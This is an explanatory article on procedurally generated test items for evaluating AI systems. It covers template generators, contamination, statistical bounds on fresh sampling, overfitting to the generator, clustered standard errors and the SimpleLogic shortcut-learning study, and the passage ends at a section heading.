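# Procedurally generated test items and overfitting to the generator

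## What is a procedurally generated test item, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A procedurally generated test item is a question, puzzle or game level that a computer program produces on demand by following a rule. Researchers use such items mainly to evaluate artificial intelligence systems. They usually evaluate these systems with benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers. Most well-known benchmarks are fixed. For example, everyone who runs the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, uses the same 5,000 problems. A generated benchmark instead uses a program that can produce a new exam for every system, so that nobody can learn the answers beforehand.

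### The parts of a generated test

The *generator* is whatever produces the items, together with its rule for sampling them. The definition includes the sampling rule because two programs that can produce exactly the same puzzles still make very different tests if one of them produces an easy puzzle nine times in ten. A single concrete item is an *instance* (in a game, a level). The generator makes its random choices from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same instance. An evaluator can publish the seed so that others can rebuild the test, or pick a new seed to get a new test. *Fresh sampling* means drawing new instances for each evaluation, after the developers can no longer change the system. *WeightBench* (2026), a test in which an AI agent must locate things such as dead neurons inside a neural network, rebuilds its networks from fresh seeds, so remembering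 positions from an earlier release doesn't help the agent.

The *verifier* is the program or model that decides whether an answer to a generated item is correct. For arithmetic, it only has to compare two numbers. For a puzzle with many valid solutions, it has to check the proposed solution against the rules. Some tests use a language model as the verifier.

Few evaluators care how a system does on one particular puzzle. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues observe in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that most experimental scores have little value in themselves and stand in for performance on a *target distribution*, the range of problems the evaluator cares about. The generator is a substitute for that range. Its *coverage* is the share of the target distribution that it can produce with reasonable probability.

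Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, the text of a lecture he gave in 2014, has a formula that shows how much the generator decides. He writes the average performance of a system π as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all problems μ in M,

where M is the set of problems, p(μ) the probability of problem μ, and E[R(π, μ)] the score that the system can expect on it. A generator supplies both M and p. Whoever writes it has therefore settled how much each sort of problem counts, perhaps without noticing.

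### Templates, programs and language models

The simplest generator is a *template*, which consists of an item with blanks, the allowed values and conditions for each blank, and a rule that computes the answer. For example, a school word problem becomes a template when someone replaces its numbers with blanks and adds those constraints and the answer rule.

Besides filling in blanks, programs can set a test item's difficulty and check the answer. *RLVE* (2025) describes a generator of sorting problems in which one program draws an array of numbers and inserts it into a fixed request to sort them in ascending order, while another checks the reply. A difficulty level, d, controls the length of the array. Simulators can also generate test items. CoinRun, the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), generates its levels by program, which let the researchers train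 agents on one set of levels and test them on another.

The generator can also be a language model. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), in which one model rewords a question from an existing benchmark, puts it to the model under test and then asks follow-up questions. The interviewer's training and instructions determine p, which nobody has written down.

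The borders are loose. The sorting program ends by filling a blank in a sentence, and a language model can write templates.

### One template worked through

GSM-Symbolic is a set of 100 templates that Mirzadeh and colleagues derived from the school word problems in an older benchmark, GSM8K. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on searching templates for difficult instances, includes one of these templates in full. In it, a cook peels food at a steady rate and sautés it in batches, and the solver must work out how long the whole job takes.

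| Blank | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| NAME | the cook | Sophia, Claire, …, Sarah |
| FOOD | what she cooks | shrimps, onions, …, clams |
| N1 | pieces peeled per minute | 4, 5, 6, …, 15 |
| N2 | pieces sautéed per batch | 20, 25, 30, …, 50 |
| T | minutes per batch | 5, 6, 7, …, 20 |
| TOTAL | pieces to prepare | 60, 70, 80, …, 200 |

There are two conditions: N1 must divide TOTAL without remainder, and so must N2. The answer is the peeling time plus the cooking time,

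TOTAL / N1 + (TOTAL / N2) × T.

Suppose the generator draws Sophia, shrimps, N1 = 8, N2 = 40, T = 7 and TOTAL = 120. Peeling takes 120 / 8 = 15 minutes. The shrimps make 120 / 40 = 3 batches, which take 3 × 7 = 21 minutes, so the answer is 36 minutes. A second draw might give Claire, onions, N1 = 9, N2 = 45, T = 11 and TOTAL = 180. Peeling then takes 20 minutes and the 4 batches take 44, so the answer is 64 minutes.

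Without the conditions, the four number blanks would allow 12 × 7 × 16 × 15 = 20,160 combinations. The conditions remove about nine tenths of them. A total of 120, for example, has seven divisors among the values of N1 and three among those of N2, which makes 21 pairs. A total of 70 has only four pairs, and 110, 130, 170 and 190 have none, so those totals can never occur although the list allows them. There are 131 pairs across all totals, and with 16 values of T that makes 2,096 number settings. With ten names and ten foods, there would be more than 200,000 different texts.

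All 2,096 instances of the template are solved with the same steps: divide, divide, multiply, add. Mondorf and colleagues say that the instances of a template share one "reasoning graph". In that sense, the template contains one problem with 2,096 sets of numbers, and GSM-Symbolic contains a hundred problems.

The conditions have other effects on the instances. The template cannot produce a problem that needs a part-filled batch, such as one where a cook has 70 shrimps and a pan that takes 30, and a pupil who understands the situation rounds up to three batches. If the target distribution is school arithmetic about work and time, this is a gap in coverage that a reader of a few sample instances would probably miss. The totals are also unevenly distributed. If the program draws values evenly and discards draws that fail the conditions, totals of 120 and 180 alone make up about a third of all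 instances. The total also limits the range of possible answers, which is 15 to 54 when TOTAL is 70 and 40 to 250 when it is 200. A property like this, which helps a solver predict the answer without solving the problem, is a *statistical feature*.

### What goes wrong with a fixed test set

The main complaint against fixed benchmarks is *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, where benchmarks are also published. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact contamination, where the training data contain the item itself, from syntactic contamination, where they contain a version with different wording or punctuation. They count both, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about the syntactic kind because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning when an item has been reworded. *Fine-Grained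 Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports Deng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could supply missing answer options from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU word for word 57% of the time, which is a sign of contamination.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated small language models to measure the effect on their scores. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the words, the scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test, which were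 practically zero. Templates also change the numbers, so this is very direct evidence in their favor. It is also an easy case, because models this small could not do competition mathematics and could only rely on memory. A large model may have both memory and some skill.

*CoEval* (2026) tested a case in which scores mix memorisation with capability. It trained a small open model to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a larger model without this training. On the memorised questions, the small model scored 1.00 and GPT-4o mini 0.845. On 100 fresh questions testing the same capability, the small model scored 0.74 and GPT-4o mini 0.81. The fresh questions were somewhat harder, which accounts for about 0.10 of the small model's 0.26 drop, because it had also scored about that much lower on them before memorisation. Memorisation accounts for the remaining 0.16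 or so, enough to rank the less capable model first on the memorised questions.

A fixed test set also becomes less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a system, even if no item enters the training data. Suppose twenty versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer scores each on the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 78% by luck, and the developer will keep that version and report its score. Real versions of one system share many of their errors, which shrinks the effect, but developers try far more than twenty versions, and many laboratories select versions this way on a popular benchmark for years.

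### More samples

Sampling new test items seems to solve both problems. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks made of datasets invite "iterative hill-climbing" on the data, but that anyone with the generating process has unlimited test data and can avoid overfitting to any chosen dataset "simply by generating more samples". Their generator builds a small neural network with random weights and uses it to sort random points on a plane into two classes. The learning method under test sees some of the labelled points and has to predict the labels of others.

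Generating more datasets does protect against a lucky or over-familiar one, but it doesn't address the choice of the process that generates them. Osband and colleagues seem to have recognized this limit. They repeated their comparison using generating networks with other widths and activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each artificial neuron) and found the results highly correlated. They also found that some of their results disagreed with earlier ones on standard datasets. One of the two explanations they suggest is that their generator has the same architecture as the methods it tests.

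*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that its library of more than 100 generators eliminates concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical. Whether that is literally true depends on how many different instances each generator can produce. If someone draws 100 instances of the cooking template, with all 2,096 number settings equally likely, the chance that at least one setting comes up twice is about nine in ten. Chen and colleagues call the overlap between separately generated versions of a test *collision*, and want evaluators to measure it before they trust a generated benchmark.

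Hernández-Orallo considered a probabilistic generator of problems, such as a grammar, a "general and elegant approach", but he thought it was hard to build one that rules out unusable or "Frankenstein" problems. Less ambitious generators vary the parameters of a prototype or automatically deform a real domain, which makes the problems more realistic but also more alike. He feared that small fixed benchmarks could be solved by a "big switch", a system that recognises which problem it has been given and plays back a stored solution. No system can store a solution for every instance of a very large generator, but it may not need to. A program that recognises the cooking problem, picks out four numbers and applies the formula will get all 2,096 settings right, but it will fail on the part-filled pan.

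Whiteson and colleagues foresaw this type of failure in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. They recommended testing agents on environments drawn from a distribution, but warned that when the distribution is public and only approximates the target, designers can build agents that do well on it and poorly on the target. They called this "uncertainty overfitting". A more descriptive name is *overfitting to the generator*, meaning improvement on fresh instances from one generator that does not carry over to the target distribution. *Generator-specific skill* is the part of a score that depends on regularities of one generator and disappears under another generator for the same ability. The risk remains even when the raw material is new each time. *EMemBench* (2026), a memory test that generates its questions from an agent's own play, acknowledges that its generation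 pipeline is fixed and that a model could still memorise patterns or templates.

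## What do fresh items guarantee, and what do they leave open?

Fresh sampling reliably measures a system's average performance on whatever the generator produces. Drawing more items doesn't help determine how close that average is to the system's performance on the target distribution. Let G be the generator's distribution over items, P the target distribution, and s(x) the system's expected score on item x, where each item is scored between 0 and 1. The system's performance on the generator is Σ G(x)·s(x), and its performance on the target is Σ P(x)·s(x). Both are the average from Hernández-Orallo's formula, with different weights.

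### The guarantee

Suppose a developer finishes a system and the evaluator then draws n items from G. Each item has an expected score of Σ G(x)·s(x), so the average over the n items has the same expected value and is an unbiased estimate of performance on G. This holds even if the developer read the generator's source code, trained on a billion of its instances and discarded a thousand earlier versions, as long as the system was final before the draw. The guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator announces the seed in advance.

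An unbiased score can still miss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities with a limited range, puts the probability of missing by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). Over T evaluations with n fresh items each, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is at most T times as large. Setting this total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

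ε = sqrt( ln(2T/δ) / (2n) ),

and with probability at least 1 − δ all T errors stay below ε.

With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 3.0 points for a single evaluation (T = 1), 5.7 points for T = 10,000 and 6.6 points for T = 1,000,000. The increase is slow because ε depends on T only through a logarithm. The bound still holds if the developer studies every result before building the next version, because each version is finished before its test items are generated.

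Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, call fresh samples the "textbook" advice for anyone whose next analysis depends on the results of the last one. But the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of analyses. Ten thousand evaluations with 2,000 items each need 20 million items. They considered this prohibitive in many applications and worked out how to reuse one dataset safely instead. A generator removes most of the difficulty because a program can easily write 20 million sorting problems, though running the systems on them still costs money.

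Luck still inflates the best of many scores, as it does on a fixed test. If 100 versions of a system would each get 70% on G in the long run, and each answers 2,000 fresh items, the highest score will be about 72.6% on average. With a generator, the evaluator can remove this excess by drawing another 2,000 items and testing only the top-scoring version on them, where its expected score is 70%.

The same excess appears when people supply the fresh items. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had as many as 27 versions in private testing in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average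 be about two standard errors above their true level. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the matter, but the two-standard-error estimate doesn't depend on that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the organisers ban withdrawing scores and cap the number of private versions. Rating the chosen version again with fresh votes would also remove this excess.

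Performance on G includes whatever the system has memorised. If a system had stored the answers to all 2,096 number settings of the cooking template, its 100% on fresh draws would accurately measure its performance on G.

### The distance from the generator to the target

A system's performance on P differs from its performance on G by

Σ (P(x) − G(x))·s(x).

Suppose a test is meant to cover four kinds of school arithmetic problem, but the generator makes too many easy ones and none that require rounding up.

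| Kind of problem | Share of P | Share of G | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Two steps | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Fractions | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Rounding up | 10% | 0% | 20% |

This system scores 88.5% on G and 76% on P. The largest gap any system could have is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the sum of the amounts by which P exceeds G. Here P exceeds G by 10 points for each of the last three kinds, so the largest possible gap is 30 points. A system that solves every one-step problem and no others reaches this limit, scoring 70% on G and 40% on P.

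Most systems will have a gap well below the distance, since only systems with very uneven skills can come close to it. If a system's best and worst scores on the different kinds of problem differ by r, its gap is at most r times the distance. For example, when the distance is 30 points, a system that scores between 70% and 90% on all four kinds can lose at most 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

An evaluator who knows the shares in P can also partly correct the score. She weights the scores on the first three kinds by their shares in P, which gives 74 points. The fourth kind can add anything from 0 to 10, so performance on P must lie between 74% and 84%. Hernández-Orallo discusses similar corrections, in which the evaluator samples some groups of problems more often than they occur and then weights the results by the size of each group. But weighting cannot determine the score on problems that the generator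 never produces.

Suppose G reproduces 70% of P in the right proportions and never produces the other 30%. A system that scores 100% on G then scores 0.7 + 0.3·r on P, where r is its unknown score on the missing part, so its score on P could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A system that scores 80% on G scores between 56% and 86% on P. If the next version scores 90% on G, its range on P is 63% to 93%. These ranges overlap, so the new version may be worse on P. This would require its score on the missing problems to fall by more than 23 points, and no test from G could reveal that drop. Using a hundred times as many items per evaluation would reduce the sampling error from 5.7 points to 0.57, but the 30 points of uncertainty would remain.

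Whether it is wrong to tune a system to G depends on P. Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting, not overfitting, when a designer specialises an agent for the target distribution at the expense of everything else. In one of their examples, a competition task, an agent must hold a helicopter near a fixed point, with a different wind velocity in each trial. If the helicopter will only meet winds from that range, in those proportions, then G equals P and a specialised agent is a good one. If the organisers had only a rough idea of the real winds, the same specialisation may be overfitting, but the scores would be the same in both cases.

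Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a similar bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009) for classifiers trained on one source of data and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and used on someone else's. The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus a term for disagreement about the correct labels. Their distance is twice the total variation distance, so in the coverage example their bound allows an error of 60% on the target, while the direct calculation allows 30%. The label term is useful here because a generator's answer rule can be wrong. If the rule rewards a wrong answer on 4% of its items, a model with a perfect score may have a true error of 4% on G, before any difference between G and P is considered.

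Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately estimate the distance between two distributions from finite samples if the distributions may be arbitrary, which makes it hard to report that distance next to the score. A sample of generated problems and a sample of real ones will probably have no item in common, but two samples of real ones might not either, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the distributions differ.

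One way to measure the distance between generated and real items is to count only the differences that a limited family of classifiers can detect. The evaluator mixes the two kinds of items and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in the family mislabels a fraction e of the generated items and the same fraction of the real ones, the distance is 2·(1 − 2e). This is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. At an error rate of 10%, it is 1.6.

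This is a sensible check, but its guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 items of each sort, the formula gives a margin of error of about 1.26 (at 95% confidence, with natural logarithms) on a scale that ends at 2. The classifier may also succeed for an irrelevant reason, such as every generated item ending with the same sentence. The distance is then large, although systems may score the same on both sorts of item. The evaluator also needs a sample of real problems, which she may not have, and if she had plenty with answers, she could test on them directly.

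### Selecting the best of many candidates

A fresh draw of items removes the luck from a winning score but not the skill that works only on this generator, because that skill works on the new items too. A simple model shows how much of a winner's lead can come from this generator-specific skill.

Write a candidate's score on G as A + S, where A is general ability, which carries over to other generators for the same ability, and S is generator-specific skill. Suppose that A and S are independent and normally distributed across candidates, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their sum then has a standard deviation of sqrt(25 + 25) = 7.07 points. The best of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 17.7 points more than the average candidate. The share of this lead that we should credit to ability is

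σA² / (σA² + σS²) = 25 / 50,

or one half. The winner is about 8.9 points better in ability, and the other 8.9 points would vanish under another generator.

Sampling noise is a minor problem by comparison. With 2,000 items, the standard error is about 1 point, so luck adds about 0.35 points to the winner's lead. Retesting the winner on fresh items removes those 0.35 points but leaves nearly all of the 8.9.

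Now suppose she scores every candidate on four generators and takes the average. If the specific skills are independent across the generators, the standard deviation of their average is 2.5 points. The winner's lead falls to about 14.0 points, but 11.2 of these come from ability, so she has picked a better system even though its score is lower. If she could observe ability directly, she would pick a system 12.5 points above the mean, so using four generators gets her about 90% of the largest possible gain in ability.

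Because this model assumes that A and S are independent, picking the top scorer improves ability on average, even with one generator, though by less than the score suggests. The best of 10,000 candidates would be better still, with ability accounting for about 13.6 points of its 27.2-point lead. Selection could instead lower ability if work on the generator's quirks comes at the expense of the ability. For example, if S has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of −0.6 with A, the best of 100 candidates scores 20.2 points above the mean, but its ability is on average 1.6 points below the mean.

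The assumption of a normal distribution can also fail, and shortcuts are a likely reason. If one candidate in 100 has found a trick worth 40 points and the others have no generator-specific skill, that candidate will win almost every time. Because the trick decides the win, the winner's expected ability is that of an average candidate. Almost all of its lead is then specific to the generator, compared with half under the normal model.

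The benefit of averaging depends on how different the four generators are. If the same team writes all four, with the same conventions about wording and difficulty, a candidate's specific skills will probably be correlated across them. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner's ability is about 9.8 points above the mean, compared with 8.9 for one generator and 11.2 for four independent ones. Adding more generators with the same correlation could raise it to at most 10.2.

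The model also treats the candidates as independent. A hundred versions from one laboratory share most of their code and training data, so they differ less than a hundred independent systems would, and the best of them stands out less. The model covers only a choice among finished systems, whereas training on a generator changes the systems themselves and can increase S much more than a choice among 100. The two standard deviations of 5 points are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. An evaluator with scores from a second generator could estimate A's actual share of the variance, since under the model's assumptions the correlation between the two sets of scores equals that share, σA²/(σA² + σS²).

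Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set from the same distribution as the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The score alone doesn't show how much of that gain is general ability and how much is familiarity with what Arena visitors ask and reward. Singh and colleagues suspect that familiarity plays a large part, and they may well be right, but checking this requires a test from a different source.

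### Counting templates

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent items. Whether instances of a template are independent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she only cares about the hundred templates in her generator, she can choose a template at random for each item, and the items are independent draws from G. But usually she wants to know about the many other templates someone could have written to test the same ability. In that case, 50 instances of the cooking problem give her a lot of evidence about that problem but very little about the other templates.

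Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The same idea works for templates. Suppose a test has k templates with n instances each, so that n now counts instances per template. Let σb² be the variance of the success rate between templates, and σw² the average variance between instances of one template. The variance of the overall mean is

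σb²/k + σw²/(kn).

More instances reduce only the second term. The standard errors below assume that both variances are 0.09, which fits a system that gets about 76% of the items right.

| Templates | Instances per template | Items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1.6 |

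Four hundred items from 400 templates give a more precise score than 5,000 items from 100 templates. With 100 templates, the standard error never falls below 3.0 points, however many items the generator produces. An evaluator who treated the 5,000 items as independent would report a standard error of 0.6 points, about a fifth of the true one, because that figure applies only to performance on those 100 templates.

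In a real test nobody knows the two variances beforehand. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that estimates the effect from the scores themselves. A cluster is a group of related questions, which in a template test means the instances of one template. For N items with scores s_i and mean s̄, the formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

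where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same cluster. If a system tends to get all the instances of a template right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If all items in a cluster always have the same score, the whole cluster counts as one observation. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the extra sum is about zero and the naive error was correct.

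Miller calculated the clustered and naive errors for Anthropic's models on three existing tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since the variance of a mean is inversely proportional to the number of independent questions, DROP's questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. It was 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages. None of these tests uses number templates, though translations of one problem are similar to instances of one template. The ratio depends on how alike a system's results are within a cluster and on how large the clusters are, so each template test needs its own calculation. In the example with 50 instances per template,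 the ratio is about 5.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for this kind of analysis, also treats repeated answers to the same question as a cluster. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get an item right once and wrong the next time. This adds a third level of variation, below templates and instances. Collecting more answers per item averages out this randomness but gives no new information about other items or templates.

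Generators without templates can also have levels. In the Neural Testbed of Osband and colleagues, the test points from one random classification problem form a cluster. Adding test points makes the score on each problem more precise, but estimating how well a method does on this type of problem in general requires more problems.

Comparing two systems takes fewer items if both answer the same ones. A hard question is usually hard for both, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would with separate questions. Under Miller's formula, the variance of the difference falls by half if the two systems' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5. (His example gives a reduction of a third, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) An evaluator who draws new items for each system loses this advantage. She can keep it and still use fresh items if she waits until both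 systems are final and gives them the same new items.

Even then, 100 templates are too few to detect small differences reliably. Suppose the two models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, again with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Miller's formula gives about 730 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Miller himself assumes a larger variance, gets 969, and advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. With 100 templates as the independent units, the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect is about 8 points, however many instances she draws from each template.

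The generator can also be treated as a cluster. All its templates share an author, a style and a view of what the ability consists of, so they are hardly independent draws from all the templates that somebody could have written. If generator-specific skill has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the selection model, then a test with 400 templates and a sampling error of 2.1 points has an error of about 5.4 points as a measure of general ability. Clustered standard errors don't include this extra error, because estimating it requires several generators and the test has only one. Whiteson and colleagues proposed, in principle, drawing generators at random from a distribution and running a series of tests from each. They noted that this differs from using one big mixed generator, because tests from the same generator are not independent.

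## How can a system answer unseen items correctly without the skill being tested?

A system can answer new items correctly by relying on statistical features that predict the right answer under one generator but may predict it badly, or not at all, under another. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used two samplers that draw logic problems in different proportions. A language model trained on problems from one sampler reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen problems from that sampler but failed on problems from the other.

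### SimpleLogic and its two samplers

A problem in the SimpleLogic collection consists of facts, rules and a query. Suppose the facts are that Alice is kind and tired. The rules are "if kind, then patient", "if patient and tired, then quiet" and "if quiet, then shy", and the query is whether Alice is quiet. The first rule makes her patient and the second makes her quiet, so the answer is True, after two steps of reasoning (depth 2). A query counts as False if it doesn't follow from the facts and rules.

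SimpleLogic problems have 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, one to three conditions per rule, and depths from 0 to 6. A simple procedure, forward chaining, solves all of them. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answers, so a solver needs no knowledge of the world.

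The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It read each problem and returned True or False in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem up to depth n − 2. One layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. They also set the weights of the standard 12-layer version by hand, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails on these problems, the reason isn't a lack of capacity.

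Drawing evenly from all possible problems would make a poor test, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other samplers:

- *Rule-Priority* (RP) draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and computes the answer by forward chaining.
- *Label-Priority* (LP) first decides which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with that decision.

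According to Zhang and colleagues, both samplers cover the whole problem space. This may slightly overstate LP's coverage. LP's pseudocode builds proofs in layers and takes all of a rule's conditions from the layer below, so it probably can't produce a problem whose only proof combines a given fact with a derived one. RP has no such restriction, so the failure of an RP-trained model on LP problems is the more informative result.

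They drew 80,000 problems from each sampler for each depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 per sampler, and split these into training, validation and test sets. They later trained a model on problems from both samplers and tested it on LP*, a version of LP adjusted so that provable queries tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
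|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well on all these problems, so a model that had learned it would perform equally well whichever sampler produced them. An evaluator with only RP could have drawn a million new problems and still measured about 95% at depth 6. Training on both samplers fixed the known failures, but a small change to one sampler brought them back.

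The LP-trained model seems to recover on RP, from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, but this probably doesn't reflect reasoning. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with similar results and also reported how often the correct answer was True or False. In their RP test set, 76% of the depth-6 queries are False, so a program that always answered False would beat the model.

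### How the number of rules gives the answer away

Adding a rule to a problem cannot make a provable statement unprovable. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have more provable queries, so a model can guess the answer from the number of rules.

Problems with three statements, A, B and C, are few enough to count by hand. A is given and the query is C. If every rule has one condition, there are six possible rules: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. C is provable if the problem contains A→C or both A→B and B→C. Suppose a rules-first generator picks a number from 1 to 4, draws that many different rules at random and then works out whether C is provable.

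| Number of rules | Possible problems | Problems where C is provable | Share True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |

A program that answers True when it counts three or more rules, and False otherwise, is right 74% of the time without reading the rules. A labels-first generator can produce the same 56 problems by flipping a coin for the answer, picking the number of rules, and drawing evenly from the problems with that number and that answer. Half of the problems with any given number of rules are then True, so the counting program scores 50%. A program that follows the rules scores 100% on both generators.

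Changing the generator doesn't expose every shortcut, though. A program that answers True whenever some rule ends in C scores 85% on the rules-first generator and 82% on the labels-first one. An evaluator who saw so small a drop might conclude that the program can reason. To catch this shortcut, she would need a generator that often includes B→C without any way to reach B.

The pattern in RP is as strong as in the small example. Among RP problems with 38 rules, 49.9% of the queries are True, and among those with 80 rules, 92.7% are. In LP, the share of True queries also tends to rise with the number of rules, but along a different curve, so a guess tuned to one sampler fits the other badly. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger number of facts also predicts True, for the same reason as a larger number of rules. A higher average number of conditions per rule predicts False, because a rule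 with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

### Taking the features out

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of RP. They discarded problems until half of those with any given number of rules were True, without changing the proportions of short and long problems. This was practical only for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up about 90% of RP. Even so, they had to generate 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they kept.

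At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on RP and 88.3% on the balanced version. The balanced problems are a subset of RP, so a model that reasoned should not have scored lower on them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was using the number of rules. Any feature correlated with the number of rules would have had the same effect, but in either case the model was guessing from a statistic.

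A model trained on the balanced version did better on LP, scoring 68.1% at depth 6 compared with 57.3% for the ordinary model. It also did slightly better on ordinary RP. Removing one feature therefore helped, but most of the errors on LP remained.

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can remove all such features together. There are too many of them, some are too complicated for a person to think of, and the cost of removing several at once rises quickly. If a share p of the problems with some feature are True, and p is above one half, balancing them by discarding requires generating

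1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. Among RP problems with 15 facts, about 91% are True, and the factor is 5.5. If the average number of conditions is also between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are True and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and the factor is 55.6. These figures are only for one combination of values, and others may be worse.

This is a good argument against balancing by discarding, but there are less wasteful methods. The labels-first generator in the small example balanced the number of rules without discarding anything. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) applies a stronger method to satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Random formulas are usually satisfiable when they have few clauses per variable and unsatisfiable when they have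 many, so the ratio is a statistical feature. The study kept this ratio close to the point where both answers are equally likely. It also included a dataset built from pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ in a single symbol. Almost every count a model could make is then the same for both answers.

Nobody can remove every feature of the text that predicts the answer, if only because the existence of a proof is one such feature. The practical question is whether any easy shortcut still scores well.

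Even a generator that covers everything and has no such bias can fail to determine what a system learns. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees pairs of binary numbers and must decide whether the first is at least as large as the second. The rule "strictly larger" gives the same answers except when the numbers are equal. With 20-bit numbers drawn uniformly at random, such ties occur about once in a million pairs. The paper's theorem implies that, for at least one of the two rules, any learner that sees fewer than about 524,000 random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the rule. Testing on new items is unlikely to reveal the error, because a test of 10,000 new pairs has only about a 1% chance of containing a tie.

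György and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for systems that are correct on every possible input, which is more than most evaluators need. If ties make up one test pair in a million, getting them wrong does no harm when they are equally rare in the target distribution, but it matters a great deal if the system will compare prices or exam marks, where ties are common.

### Models that write out their steps

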